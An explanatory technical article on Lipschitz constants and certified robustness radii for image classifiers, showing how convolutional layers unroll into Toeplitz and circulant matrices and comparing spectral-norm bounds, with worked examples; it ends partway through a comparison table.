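# Why certified Lipschitz bounds for convolutional networks are loose, and what unrolling convolutions into Toeplitz matrices shows

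## What is a Lipschitz constant, and how does it certify a classifier?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If an image classifier has a small constant, a small change to the image changes the class scores only a little. Anyone who knows the constant can calculate how large a change to the image is guaranteed to leave the predicted class the same. Nobody can compute the constant exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers compute upper bounds instead. For ordinary convolutional networks, those bounds exceed every measured sensitivity, by factors ranging from about three in small networks to tens of orders of magnitude in deep ones.

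Interest in the Lipschitz constant grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets them wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they used an optimiser to search for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. With changes that were hard to see, they got AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network, to label a series of correctly recognised photographs "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Linear classifiers have the same problem, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*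 (2014) pointed out, so depth is not the cause.

Many defences withstood the attacks their inventors tried but failed against stronger ones, so surviving an attack proves little. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) notes that attackers broke many of the defences in papers accepted at one 2018 conference soon after acceptances were announced. A bound on the Lipschitz constant covers every change to the input up to a certain size, including those no one has thought of.

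### The constant of a matrix and of a network

A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two images, ‖x − y‖ adds up the squared differences over all pixel values and takes the root.

The simplest case is a linear layer, f(x) = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector. Subtracting two outputs cancels b and leaves W(x − y), so the Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector, called the spectral norm of W. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and sends (1, −1) to itself. These two directions are perpendicular, so any vector is the sum of a part of length a along the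 first and a part of length b along the second. The matrix turns these into parts of length 3a and b, which are still perpendicular. The squared length therefore goes from a² + b² to 9a² + b², which is at most 9(a² + b²). The Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 3, even though no entry of the matrix is larger than 2.

The stretch factors 3 and 1 are the singular values of this matrix. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, which are generally different from the input directions. The largest stretch factor is the spectral norm.

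A network alternates linear layers with a simple nonlinear step, most often the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and the record of which are on is the activation pattern. While the pattern stays the same, the ReLU step amounts to multiplication by a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros. A network with one hidden layer then computes

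f(x) = W₂ D (W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

which is again a matrix times x plus a constant. The matrix W₂DW₁ is the Jacobian, the table of the partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Inputs that share a pattern make up a region with flat sides, and the whole network is a patchwork of linear maps that join without jumps.

The Lipschitz constant of such a piecewise linear function is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all the regions. The straight line from x to y crosses finitely many regions, and in each one the output changes by at most that region's spectral norm times the length of the line inside it. The total change is therefore at most the largest norm times ‖x − y‖. Two points inside the region with the largest norm attain this bound if they are separated along the direction that its Jacobian stretches most.

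For example, the function f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has slope 3 to the right of zero and slope −1 to the left, so its Lipschitz constant is 3. Its two units could in principle produce four on/off patterns, but only patterns that some input produces count towards the constant. No value of x turns both units on, so the slope of 2 for that pattern never occurs.

The exact constant is hard to compute because it depends on which activation patterns occur, and a network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ of them. The problem is NP-hard, as Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) recount in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, and under a standard conjecture in complexity theory even a good approximation is intractable in general. Exact methods based on integer programming exist, but they work only for small networks. Any network made of linear layers and ReLUs has a finite constant,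 but standard attention layers, the core of transformer models, have no finite constant over all inputs.

### From a margin to a certified radius

For an image x, a classifier computes a list of scores F(x), one for each class, and predicts the class a with the highest score. The margin M is the score of a minus the second-highest score. If F has Lipschitz constant L, then by definition, adding a change δ to the image moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖.

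The prediction can change only if this movement closes the gap between class a and some rival class j. The gap F_a − F_j is the inner product of the score list with a vector that has 1 in position a, −1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. That vector has length √2. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the gap changes by at most √2·L‖δ‖. The difference of two class scores therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2·L. The factor is √2 rather than 2 because L‖δ‖ bounds the movement of the whole score list, so either score can move that far alone, but both cannot do so at once. The gap shrinks most when F_a falls and F_j rises by L‖δ‖/√2 each.

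Every rival starts at least M behind. None can catch up as long as √2·L‖δ‖ < M, so the prediction is safe against every change smaller than

r = M / (√2·L).

This r is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result in 2018 and built a training method on it. The field still uses this formula. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make it the central theorem of their tutorial, *Lipschitz Thinking*, and *LiST* (2026) takes its certified radius from the same source. The main attraction is that certification takes little computation, since you only have to bound L once, after training, and each certificate then takes a single run of the network. By contrast, complete verification, which determines whether any harmful change of a given size exists for a given input, is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

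Suppose a network gives an image the scores 8, 3 and 1, and its Lipschitz constant is 10. The margin is 8 − 3 = 5, so the certified radius is 5/(1.414 × 10), or about 0.35. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker could change a single value by about 35% of its range without changing the prediction. If the change is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image, each value can shift by about 1.6 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

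Now suppose the best available upper bound on L is 1,000. The network is as robust as before, but the certified radius shrinks to 0.0035. Changing one pixel value by one brightness step already moves the image by 0.0039, so the certificate doesn't cover any change that an ordinary image file could contain.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also gave a sharper bound, which they used in their experiments. Suppose the last layer is linear, with one row of weights w per class, and L′ bounds the Lipschitz constant of everything before it. Then the difference between the scores of classes a and j has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖w_a − w_j‖·L′. If L is L′ times the spectral norm of the last layer, this bound is at most √2·L, and it is smaller for classes with similar weights.

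The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues stress that a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Researchers therefore usually measure certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and local constants

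Since L is unknown, a certificate has to use an upper bound on it. The bound may make the radius smaller than it could be, but the guarantee still holds. If the estimate is below L, the radius is too large and may contain an adversarial example. In the example above, using 5 instead of the true 10 would double the claimed radius to 0.71, with no proof for the outer half. This mistake is easy to make because the power method, the usual algorithm for spectral norms, approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early inflates every radius computed from the result.

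Lower bounds are much easier to find. For any two inputs, L is at least the change in output divided by the change in input. The constant on a region is also at least the spectral norm of the Jacobian at any single input inside it. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues includes an ordinary 56-layer network (ResNet-56) whose margin on a small photograph falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. Margins change by at most √2·L times the distance, so that network's Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(1.414 × 0.07), or about 100. The tutorial also includes a network built to have a constant of at most 1. Because the certified radius depends on the constant as well as the margin, this network needs a margin of only 0.34 to certify a radius of about 0.24 around the same photograph.

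A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant cannot certify a classifier, but it limits how much an upper bound can be improved. If the two are close, the upper bound is nearly exact. If they are far apart, the upper bound may be loose, or the search for steep places may have missed the steepest one, and the ratio between the bounds does not show which. Szegedy and colleagues similarly noted in 2013 that small upper bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist.

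The certificates so far use the global constant, which must hold for all inputs, including arrays that look nothing like images. A certificate for one image only needs a constant that holds near that image. If L_R is a valid constant for all inputs within distance R of the image, the prediction is safe up to a distance of M/(√2·L_R) or R, whichever is smaller. For example, the function 3·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has global constant 3, but within a distance of 4 around x = −4 its slope is always −1, so the local constant is 1. The certified distance there can be up to three times as large.

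A local Lipschitz constant is hard to prove because the Jacobian at the image is not enough, since the network may be steeper at nearby points. Fast-Lip, a method in the review by Luo and colleagues, finds which ReLU units must stay on or off within the chosen distance and allows for both states in the rest, which gives an upper bound. Another method, CLEVER, samples gradients near the image and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the largest one. Its estimates are often closer to the true constant, but they can't certify a classifier because they may be too low.

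Tsuzuku and colleagues ordered these quantities by size. The radius from a computed upper bound is at most the radius from the exact global constant, which is at most the radius from the exact local constant, which is at most the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Each of these inequalities can be loose. Even the radius from the exact local constant can fall short of the true distance, because the steepest slope near an image may cover only part of the way to the decision boundary or lead in another direction.

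### Convolutional layers

A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output values. For a 32 × 32 colour image and an output of the same size, that is more than nine million weights. A convolutional layer uses far fewer because it reuses the same weights across the image. It slides a kernel, a small grid of weights that is often 3 × 3, over the image. At each position, it multiplies the values under the kernel by the weights and adds up the products to get one output value.

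Images and layer outputs are stacks of such grids, and each grid is called a channel. A colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue. A layer computes each output channel by applying a separate kernel to each input channel and adding the results. Each output channel has its own set of kernels, so the layer's weights form a four-dimensional array. In *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) write the array's size as cout × cin × s × s, for output channels, input channels, and the height and width of the kernel. The first layer of AlexNet takes 3 channels to 96 with 11 × 11 kernels, so it has 34,848 weights.

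Stride and padding also determine the size of the output. The stride is the number of pixels the kernel moves between positions, which is 4 in that first layer of AlexNet. Padding is a border added around the image so that the kernel can also sit at the edges. With a stride of 1, a 3 × 3 kernel fits into a 5 × 5 image in nine positions, so the output is 3 × 3. Adding a border one pixel wide makes the output 5 × 5, and increasing the stride to 2 then reduces it to 3 × 3. Most networks fill the border with zeros. Circular padding fills it with values from the opposite edge, as though the image wrapped around. Few practical networks use circular padding, but it makes the mathematics much easier.

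A convolution is a linear map because each output value is a weighted sum of input values. Its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of the matrix that maps the whole input to the whole output, and this can be larger than the Euclidean norm of the kernel. For example, on a one-dimensional signal with circular padding, the kernel (1, 1) adds each value to its right-hand neighbour. The kernel's norm is about 1.41, but the convolution doubles a constant signal, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 2. It is also at most 2, because the output is the sum of the signal and a shifted copy with the same norm. The two numbers differ because the kernel's positions overlap, so each input value enters two of the sums.

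## How is a convolution written as one large matrix?

Each output value of a convolution is a weighted sum of all the input values, and the weights for each output form one row of the matrix. Most of the weights are zero because each output depends on only a few neighbouring inputs.

Take the kernel (1, 2, 1) and a signal of four values, x₁ to x₄, with a zero added at each end. In the first position the left-hand weight falls on the padding, so the output is 2x₁ + x₂. The second output is x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, and so on. The four rows of weights are

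```
2 1 0 0
1 2 1 0
0 1 2 1
0 0 1 2
```

Multiplying this matrix by the signal (1, 0, 3, 2) gives (2, 4, 8, 7), the same result as sliding the kernel along the signal. Each diagonal from upper left to lower right repeats a single value, which is the defining property of a Toeplitz matrix. The values repeat because the rows share the kernel's weights, with each row applying the kernel one place further along the signal than the row above.

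With circular padding, the weights that fell on the padding now fall on the value at the opposite end:

```
2 1 0 1
1 2 1 0
0 1 2 1
1 0 1 2
```

The output for the same signal becomes (4, 4, 8, 8). Each row of this matrix is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front, so the matrix is circulant. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) gives the same pair of matrices for a general kernel of three weights. Circulant matrices are a special case of Toeplitz matrices. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (Araujo, 2021) explains that an n × n Toeplitz matrix is determined by 2n − 1 values, one per diagonal, and a circulant one by only n.

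The circular matrix has spectral norm 4, the sum of its kernel's weights, just as the kernel (1, 1) gave 2. The zero-padded matrix has spectral norm 3.618, which it reaches on the signal (1, 1.618, 1.618, 1). Padding affects only the two ends of the signal, so the difference between the norms shrinks as the signal gets longer. For a signal of 32 values, the zero-padded norm is 3.991.

### From signals to images

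An image must also be flattened into a single vector by placing its rows one after another. This keeps every pixel value, so it doesn't change the image's Euclidean length or the convolution's Lipschitz constant.

*A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (2016) gives the matrix for a 3 × 3 kernel on a 4 × 4 image without padding. The kernel fits in four positions, so the matrix has 4 rows and 16 columns. Its first row contains the top three weights of the kernel, a zero, the middle three, another zero, the bottom three, and then five zeros. The two single zeros are for the last pixels of the first and second image rows, which the kernel doesn't cover in this position.

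The structure is easier to see with padding. Suppose the kernel has rows (1, 2, 1), (2, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 1), a common blurring filter, and the 4 × 4 image has a border of zeros. To compute one row of the output, the layer applies (1, 2, 1) to the image row above, twice that kernel to the row itself, and (1, 2, 1) to the row below. If A is the 4 × 4 Toeplitz matrix from the first example, the whole 16 × 16 matrix is

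```
2A  A   0   0
A   2A  A   0
0   A   2A  A
0   0   A   2A
```

The blocks repeat along diagonals, and so do the entries inside each block, which makes the matrix doubly block Toeplitz. The matrix as a whole isn't Toeplitz, because the diagonal just above the main one runs 2, 2, 2, 0, 2, 2, 2, 0 and so on. The zeros appear because the last pixel of one image row and the first pixel of the next are neighbours in the vector but not in the image. With circular padding, both the blocks and their arrangement wrap around, and the matrix is doubly block circulant.

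Each row of the matrix contains the weights behind one output pixel. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) points out that rows for border pixels have fewer nonzero entries, because some of the kernel lies on the padding. Each column contains the layer's response to an image with a 1 at one pixel and 0 everywhere else, which is how *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines the columns. Ordinary software can therefore build the matrix by running the layer, without its bias, on one such image per input value.

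### Several channels, and stride

With several channels, each pair of an input and an output channel has its own doubly block Toeplitz matrix. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) arranges these matrices in a grid, with a row of blocks for each output channel and a column of blocks for each input channel. Multiplying the grid by the stacked input channels adds up the input channels' contributions to each output channel, as the layer does.

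Grishina and colleagues flatten the image in a different order, keeping all the channels of a pixel together. Their matrix is doubly block Toeplitz as a whole, and its smallest blocks are full matrices with one weight for each pair of channels. Changing the order only rearranges the rows and columns, so the singular values stay the same.

A stride greater than 1 removes rows. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) writes a strided layer as the Toeplitz matrix followed by a selection matrix, which is the identity when the stride is 1. With a stride of 2, the circular example keeps its first and third rows:

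```
2 1 0 1
0 1 2 1
```

Removing outputs can never increase the norm, and here it falls from 4 to 2.828. The rows now shift by two places at a time, so the matrix is no longer Toeplitz, but regrouping the input restores the structure. If you put x₁ and x₃ in one channel and x₂ and x₄ in another, the columns become

```
2 0 | 1 1
0 2 | 1 1
```

and each half is circulant. Grishina and colleagues use the same regrouping for images, turning a convolution with stride s into one with stride 1 and s² times as many input channels. Results about ordinary convolutions then apply to strided ones as well.

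### How large the matrix is

A layer with c_in input channels and c_out output channels on an n × n image, with stride 1 and an output of the same size, has a matrix with c_out·n² rows and c_in·n² columns. For a 3 × 3 layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image, the matrix is 65,536 by 65,536 and has about 4.3 billion entries, although the layer has only 36,864 weights.

Nearly all the entries are zero. With circular padding, each weight appears once for each of the 1,024 pixels, so 37.7 million entries, or 0.9% of the total, are nonzero. Zero padding leaves slightly fewer. *A Simple Sparse Matrix Vector Multiplication Approach to Padded Convolution* (Chaudhry, 2024) derives a formula for the number of nonzero entries in a single-channel convolution. In each direction, the 32 kernel positions use 3 weights each, and 2 of these 96 weights fall on the padding. That leaves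 94, so each pair of input and output channels has 94² = 8,836 nonzero entries, and all 4,096 pairs together have 36.2 million.

At four bytes per number, the full matrix would take up about 17 gigabytes. A sparse format stores only the nonzero values, the column of each, and where each row starts. This reduces the matrix to about 290 megabytes, which fits on an ordinary computer but is still some 2,000 times the size of the kernel.

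Chaudhry proposes using the sparse matrix to run convolutions faster, because it leaves out multiplications by the padding zeros. This avoids only 4% of the multiplications in the layer above, but 31% on a 4 × 4 image, where a 3 × 3 kernel needs 100 multiplications per pair of channels instead of 144.

Sparse storage doesn't help with calculations that fill in the zeros, such as a standard singular value decomposition, which takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix size. Doubling the height and width of the image makes the matrix four times as large in each dimension, so the decomposition takes about 64 times as long. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, built explicit matrices to get exact norms for comparison, but had to stop at 32 channels on 32 × 32 inputs because larger matrices would not fit in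 memory.

### Using the matrix without building it

Many calculations only require multiplying the matrix W, or its transpose, by a vector. Multiplying by W is the same as running the layer without its bias, and multiplying by the transpose is the same as the backward pass, the training step that carries gradients from a layer's output back to its input. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example in which a 4 × 9 matrix maps a 3 × 3 image to a 2 × 2 output, and its 9 × 4 transpose maps gradients from the output back to the image.

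Gouk and colleagues use these two operations to estimate the spectral norm of W without ever storing it. Existing software implements both and handles padding and stride automatically. For any circulant matrix, the Fourier transform gives another fast way to multiply by a signal. Araujo describes transforming the signal and the first column of the matrix, multiplying them entry by entry, and transforming back, which takes on the order of n log n operations.

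Some methods need the entries of the matrix. LipSDP, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of a whole network by semidefinite programming, needs them because it puts the weight matrices of all the layers into one large matrix inequality.

### The patch matrix

"Unrolling" also has an older meaning. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006), in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, unrolled convolutions to make them run faster. Their method copies each image patch that the kernel covers into a column of a patch matrix, and reshapes the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel. The product of the two matrices contains all the outputs. Computers multiply dense matrices efficiently, and on character recognition the method ran 2.4 to 3 times as fast with an optimised library for such products. Programmers call the copying step im2col.

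For the signal (1, 0, 3, 2) with circular padding, the patches are (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 3), (0, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 1). The reshaped kernel is the row (1, 2, 1), and multiplying it by the four patches gives 4, 4, 8 and 8, as before. In the 64-channel layer, the reshaped kernel is 64 × 576 and the patch matrix is 576 × 1,024. Both are far smaller than the 65,536 × 65,536 matrix that acts on the image itself.

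The spectral norm of this small reshaped kernel can be smaller than the norm of the layer. For (1, 2, 1), the reshaped kernel has norm √6, or about 2.449, but the circular layer has norm 4. The two differ because the reshaped kernel acts on the patches, which together have a larger norm than the signal because neighbouring patches overlap. In the example, the squares of the signal values add up to 14, and the squares of all the patch values add up to 42, three times as much, because every value appears in three patches.

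We can correct the number by including the copying, which multiplies the length by √3. The reshaped kernel then multiplies it by at most 2.449, so the layer's norm is at most √3 × 2.449 = 4.243. This bound is slightly too high because reaching it would require every patch to be proportional to (1, 2, 1), which is impossible when the patches overlap.

For images, the same argument gives a factor of √9 = 3 for a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that, in general, the layer's norm lies between the norm of the reshaped kernel and √m times that norm, where m is the largest number of patches that contain the same pixel. The lower limit holds because the layer applies the whole reshaped kernel to at least one patch. A larger stride reduces m because the patches overlap less. With a stride of 2, a 3 × 3 kernel covers each pixel at most four times, so the factor falls from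 3 to 2.

The true norm's position in this range depends on the kernel. The following values are for a signal of length four with circular padding.

| Kernel | Norm of reshaped kernel | Norm of layer | √3 × norm of reshaped kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.732 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1.414 | 2 | 2.449 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 2.449 | 4 | 4.243 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.732 | 3 | 3 |

The first kernel copies the signal unchanged, and its layer norm equals the lower limit. The last kernel's layer norm equals the upper limit. No fixed correction factor is right for every kernel, and one that is safe for all of them is too large for some. According to *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), training a network to keep the corrected bound below a limit pushes it towards layers with smaller Lipschitz constants than the limit allows, so the network can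 represent fewer functions.

Using a smaller factor can give a bound below the true norm. With zero padding, values near the edge appear in fewer patches, and *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) proposes using the average number of copies instead of the maximum. For example, a layer's three output channels could copy the left neighbour, the value itself and the right neighbour. Its reshaped kernel is then the identity matrix, with norm 1. A signal of four values with a single 1 in the second position and zeros elsewhere produces three ones in the output, so the layer's norm is at least √3 = 1.732. The average number of copies is 2.5, which gives a bound of only √2.5 = 1.581. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 image, the average gives a factor of 2.94 instead of 3. The difference is only 2%, but a certificate requires a bound that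 is never below the true norm.

Leaving out the factor is a bigger mistake. Gouk and colleagues criticised two earlier methods for controlling the spectral norm, one by Yoshida and Miyato and one by Miyato and colleagues, because both computed the norm of the reshaped kernel rather than of the convolution's full matrix. They compared the two norms on random single-filter kernels and found them very different every time. A certificate that used 2.449 for the circular (1, 2, 1) layer would overstate the certified radius by a factor of 1.63, and for a 3 × 3 image kernel the error can reach a factor of 3 in each layer.

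Orthogonality of the reshaped kernel doesn't guarantee orthogonality of the layer either. A square matrix is orthogonal if it preserves the length of every vector. Wang and colleagues proved that an orthogonal reshaped kernel is necessary but not sufficient for an orthogonal convolution. For instance, the kernel (1, 1, 1)/√3 has length 1, so as a single row it meets the condition. But the circular layer built from it multiplies the constant signal by 1.732 and the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) by −0.577.

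Wang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the copying step, which they say stretches different inputs by very different amounts. With circular padding and a stride of 1, however, every value appears in the same number of patches, so copying stretches all inputs equally and can't be the cause. The remaining explanation is that the patches overlap. Patches from an actual signal must agree on the values they share, so the kernel acts on only certain combinations of patches.

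### What an unrolled network is good for

*Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (Bose, 2022) presents the Toeplitz matrix and the patch matrix as two ways to turn a convolutional network into a fully connected one, but only the Toeplitz matrix does this directly. A fully connected layer multiplies the flattened input by one weight matrix, whereas the patch method multiplies a matrix of copied patches by the reshaped kernel. The copying can also be written as a matrix, but combining it with the kernel gives the large Toeplitz-structured matrix again.

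Bose bounds the Lipschitz constant by the product of the layers' norms, and allows either construction for computing those norms. If the reshaped kernels are used without correction, the product may be smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. Bose does not state which construction produced the bounds in the paper's experiments.

Bose also describes Toeplitz matrices as a special subset of doubly block circulant ones, which reverses the relationship. The first matrix in this section is Toeplitz, but it has zeros in two corners where a circulant matrix would need ones. You can cut a Toeplitz matrix out of a larger circulant one, which amounts to zero-padding the signal before wrapping it around, but the smaller matrix is still not circulant.

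Once every convolution is a matrix, the rest of the network needs little change. ReLU acts on each value separately, so flattening doesn't affect it. Average pooling, which replaces each patch with its mean, is a convolution with equal weights. After training, batch normalisation scales and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, so it can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrix and bias. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch, is not linear and needs separate treatment.

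The unrolled network computes the same output as the original for every input, so it has the same Lipschitz constant. Each layer's norm is also unchanged, so the product bound is the same if the layer norms are exact. Unrolling by itself therefore doesn't tighten a bound. It also ties the network to one image size, whereas the original convolutional layers can run on images of any size.

Unrolling a convolution into a matrix lets us apply any method written for fully connected networks. Luo and colleagues state LipSDP for such networks, with a full weight matrix for each layer. According to *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024), running LipSDP on unrolled convolutions can give tighter bounds than a related method that keeps the convolutional structure. However, *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks*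 (2022) found that the computation time rises steeply with the length of the input, even for a network with three small layers.

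## How accurately can the norm of one convolutional layer be bounded?

Current methods bound the norm of an ordinary convolutional layer to within about 1% in a few milliseconds. Other methods give bounds up to about eight times too high, and some give estimates below the true norm. Most of the theory behind these methods starts from how a convolution acts on waves.

### One small matrix per frequency

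With circular padding, a convolution turns every wave that fits around the signal into the same wave, made larger or smaller and possibly shifted along. To see this, write the wave as xⱼ = e^(iωj), where j is the position and ω is the angle by which the wave advances per position. The complex exponential records the height and the shift of the wave in one number. The kernel (1, 2, 1) then produces

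xⱼ₋₁ + 2xⱼ + xⱼ₊₁ = (e^(−iω) + 2 + e^(iω)) xⱼ = (2 + 2 cos ω) xⱼ.

The factor 2 + 2 cos ω is the kernel's frequency response. The waves that fit a signal of four values advance by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° per position, and their factors are 4, 2, 0 and 2. These waves are perpendicular to each other and every signal is a sum of them, so no signal can grow by more than the largest factor, and the layer's norm is 4.

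At ω = 0 the response is the sum of the weights. If all the weights are positive, no other frequency has a larger response, so the sum is the norm, as *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves for circular layers with one input and one output channel. If the weights have mixed signs, the largest response can be at another frequency. For example, the response of (1, 0, −1) has size 2|sin ω|, which is zero for a constant signal (ω = 0) and reaches its maximum of 2 at ω = 90°.

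A wave in an n × n image has a vertical and a horizontal frequency, which gives n² possible frequency pairs. Each combination of an input and an output channel has its own response, so the responses at one frequency pair form a c_out × c_in matrix. The norm of the layer is the largest spectral norm among these n² matrices.

For example, suppose a layer on a one-dimensional signal has one input channel and two output channels, with kernels (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0, −1). At frequency ω, the layer's matrix is a column whose entries have magnitudes 2 + 2 cos ω and 2|sin ω|. Their squares add up to 8 + 8 cos ω, which has a maximum of 16 at ω = 0, so the norm is 4. The second kernel adds nothing to the norm because its response is zero at that frequency.

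Sedghi, Gupta and Long published this method for convolutional layers in 2019. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) restates it and compares it with faster ones. For a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image, the method replaces one matrix of 65,536 rows with 1,024 matrices of 64 rows each, which cuts the work of a singular value decomposition by a factor of about a million. The method is still slow for large networks. Delattre and colleagues needed 725 seconds to process all the layers of ResNet152, a 152-layer image classifier.

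Later work reduces the time spent on the transform. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) computes N singular values in time proportional to N, whereas the fast Fourier transform takes time proportional to N log N. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) avoids the transform by training the frequency response instead of a kernel, so the norm of a one-dimensional layer is the largest stored value.

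### Zero padding and the peak of the response

Most networks use zero padding, for which waves no longer pass through unchanged. Near the edge, the kernel meets zeros where the wave would have continued. The frequency response still limits the norm, though, because of a classical theorem about Toeplitz matrices. If T is the matrix of a zero-padded convolution with one input and one output channel, and f is its frequency response, then

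‖T‖ ≤ max |f(ω)|,

where the maximum runs over every angle ω, including those of waves that don't fit on the signal. Araujo and colleagues extended the theorem to doubly block Toeplitz matrices and to stacks of them. For any number of input and output channels, *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) gives the corresponding result, with the spectral norm of the channel matrix in place of |f(ω)|.

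A zero-padded convolution can be computed with a circular one. If the kernel reaches d values to each side, we can add d zeros to the end of the signal, run a circular convolution on the longer signal, and delete the last d outputs. The result is the same as with zero padding because the added zeros keep the kernel from covering the start and end of the signal at once. Adding zeros doesn't change the Euclidean norm of the signal, and deleting outputs can't increase the Euclidean norm of the output. The norm of the zero-padded convolution is therefore at most that of the circular convolution at size n + d, which is at most the peak of the response.

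*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) relies on the same two facts to keep its certificates valid when it pads images before a circular convolution and crops them afterwards.

For (1, 2, 1) we can compare the peak with the exact norm. On a signal of n values, the zero-padded norm is

2 + 2 cos(π/(n + 1)).

This reproduces the earlier values of 3.618 for n = 4 and 3.991 for n = 32, and gives 3.9998 for n = 224. Doubling the signal length reduces the difference from the peak of 4 to about a quarter. The two-dimensional blurring filter built from the same weights has a peak of 16, and its zero-padded norm is 15.93 on a 32 × 32 image and 14.81 on a 7 × 7 one. The peak is therefore a tight bound except on very small images. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) cites the general result that the zero-padded norm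 approaches the peak as the image grows.

The circular norm at the original size n is a different matter, since it can be smaller than the zero-padded norm. Take the kernel (1, −1), which subtracts each value's neighbour from it. Its response peaks at 2 for a signal that alternates between plus and minus, but an alternating signal doesn't fit around a circle of three values. The closest waves advance by 120° or 240° per position, and the convolution scales them by 1.732. With zero padding the matrix is

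```
1 -1  0
0  1 -1
0  0  1
```

and its norm is 1.802. A certificate based on the circular norm would be invalid here, although the error is only 4%. On seven values it is 0.3%. Computing the circular norm with one extra value removes the problem: on four values the alternating signal fits, and the norm is 2. For a 3 × 3 layer on 32 × 32 images, it is enough to use the frequencies of a 33 × 33 image.

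Since a larger stride only removes rows from the matrix, the bound also holds for strided layers, though it may be loose.

### Searching for the peak on a grid

Araujo and colleagues turned the Toeplitz theorem into a method called LipBound, which doesn't depend on the image size. For each output channel, it finds the frequency at which the responses to all input channels, combined as the root of the sum of their squares, are largest. It then combines these peaks over the output channels in the same way:

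LipBound = √( Σ_out max_ω Σ_in |f(ω)|² ).

Finding the maximum of such a function is NP-hard in general. But an image convolution has only two frequencies and a small kernel, so Araujo and colleagues evaluate the response on a regular grid and take the largest value. For 3 × 3 kernels, they use ten angles in each direction, or 100 points.

The maximum over a grid of angles can be lower than the true peak. With ten angles, the grid contains 72° and 108° but not 90°, where the response of (1, 0, −1) peaks. The maximum over this grid is 1.902, but the zero-padded norm on a signal of 32 values is 1.991. The number that the program returns may therefore be below the norm, even though the theorem gives an upper bound.

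Araujo and colleagues give a correction that turns the largest grid value into a rigorous upper bound. If the kernel reaches d values to each side and the grid has S angles per direction, the true peak is at most 1/(1 − 2d/S) times the largest grid value. For a 3 × 3 kernel (d = 1) and ten angles per direction, this factor is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25, which multiplies to about 87 over 20 layers. A grid with 100 angles per direction reduces the factor to 1.02 per layer and about 1.5 over 20 layers, but requires 100 times as many evaluations.

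To test their method, Araujo and colleagues took 20 kernels from a trained network and divided each method's result by the largest singular value of the unrolled matrix. They report these average ratios:

| Method | 1 × 3 × 3 kernels | 32 × 3 × 3 kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Circular norm (Sedghi, Gupta and Long) | 0.431 | 0.666 |
| Reshaped kernel (Singla and Feizi) | 1.293 | 1.441 |
| Power iteration, 10 steps | 0.973 | 0.972 |
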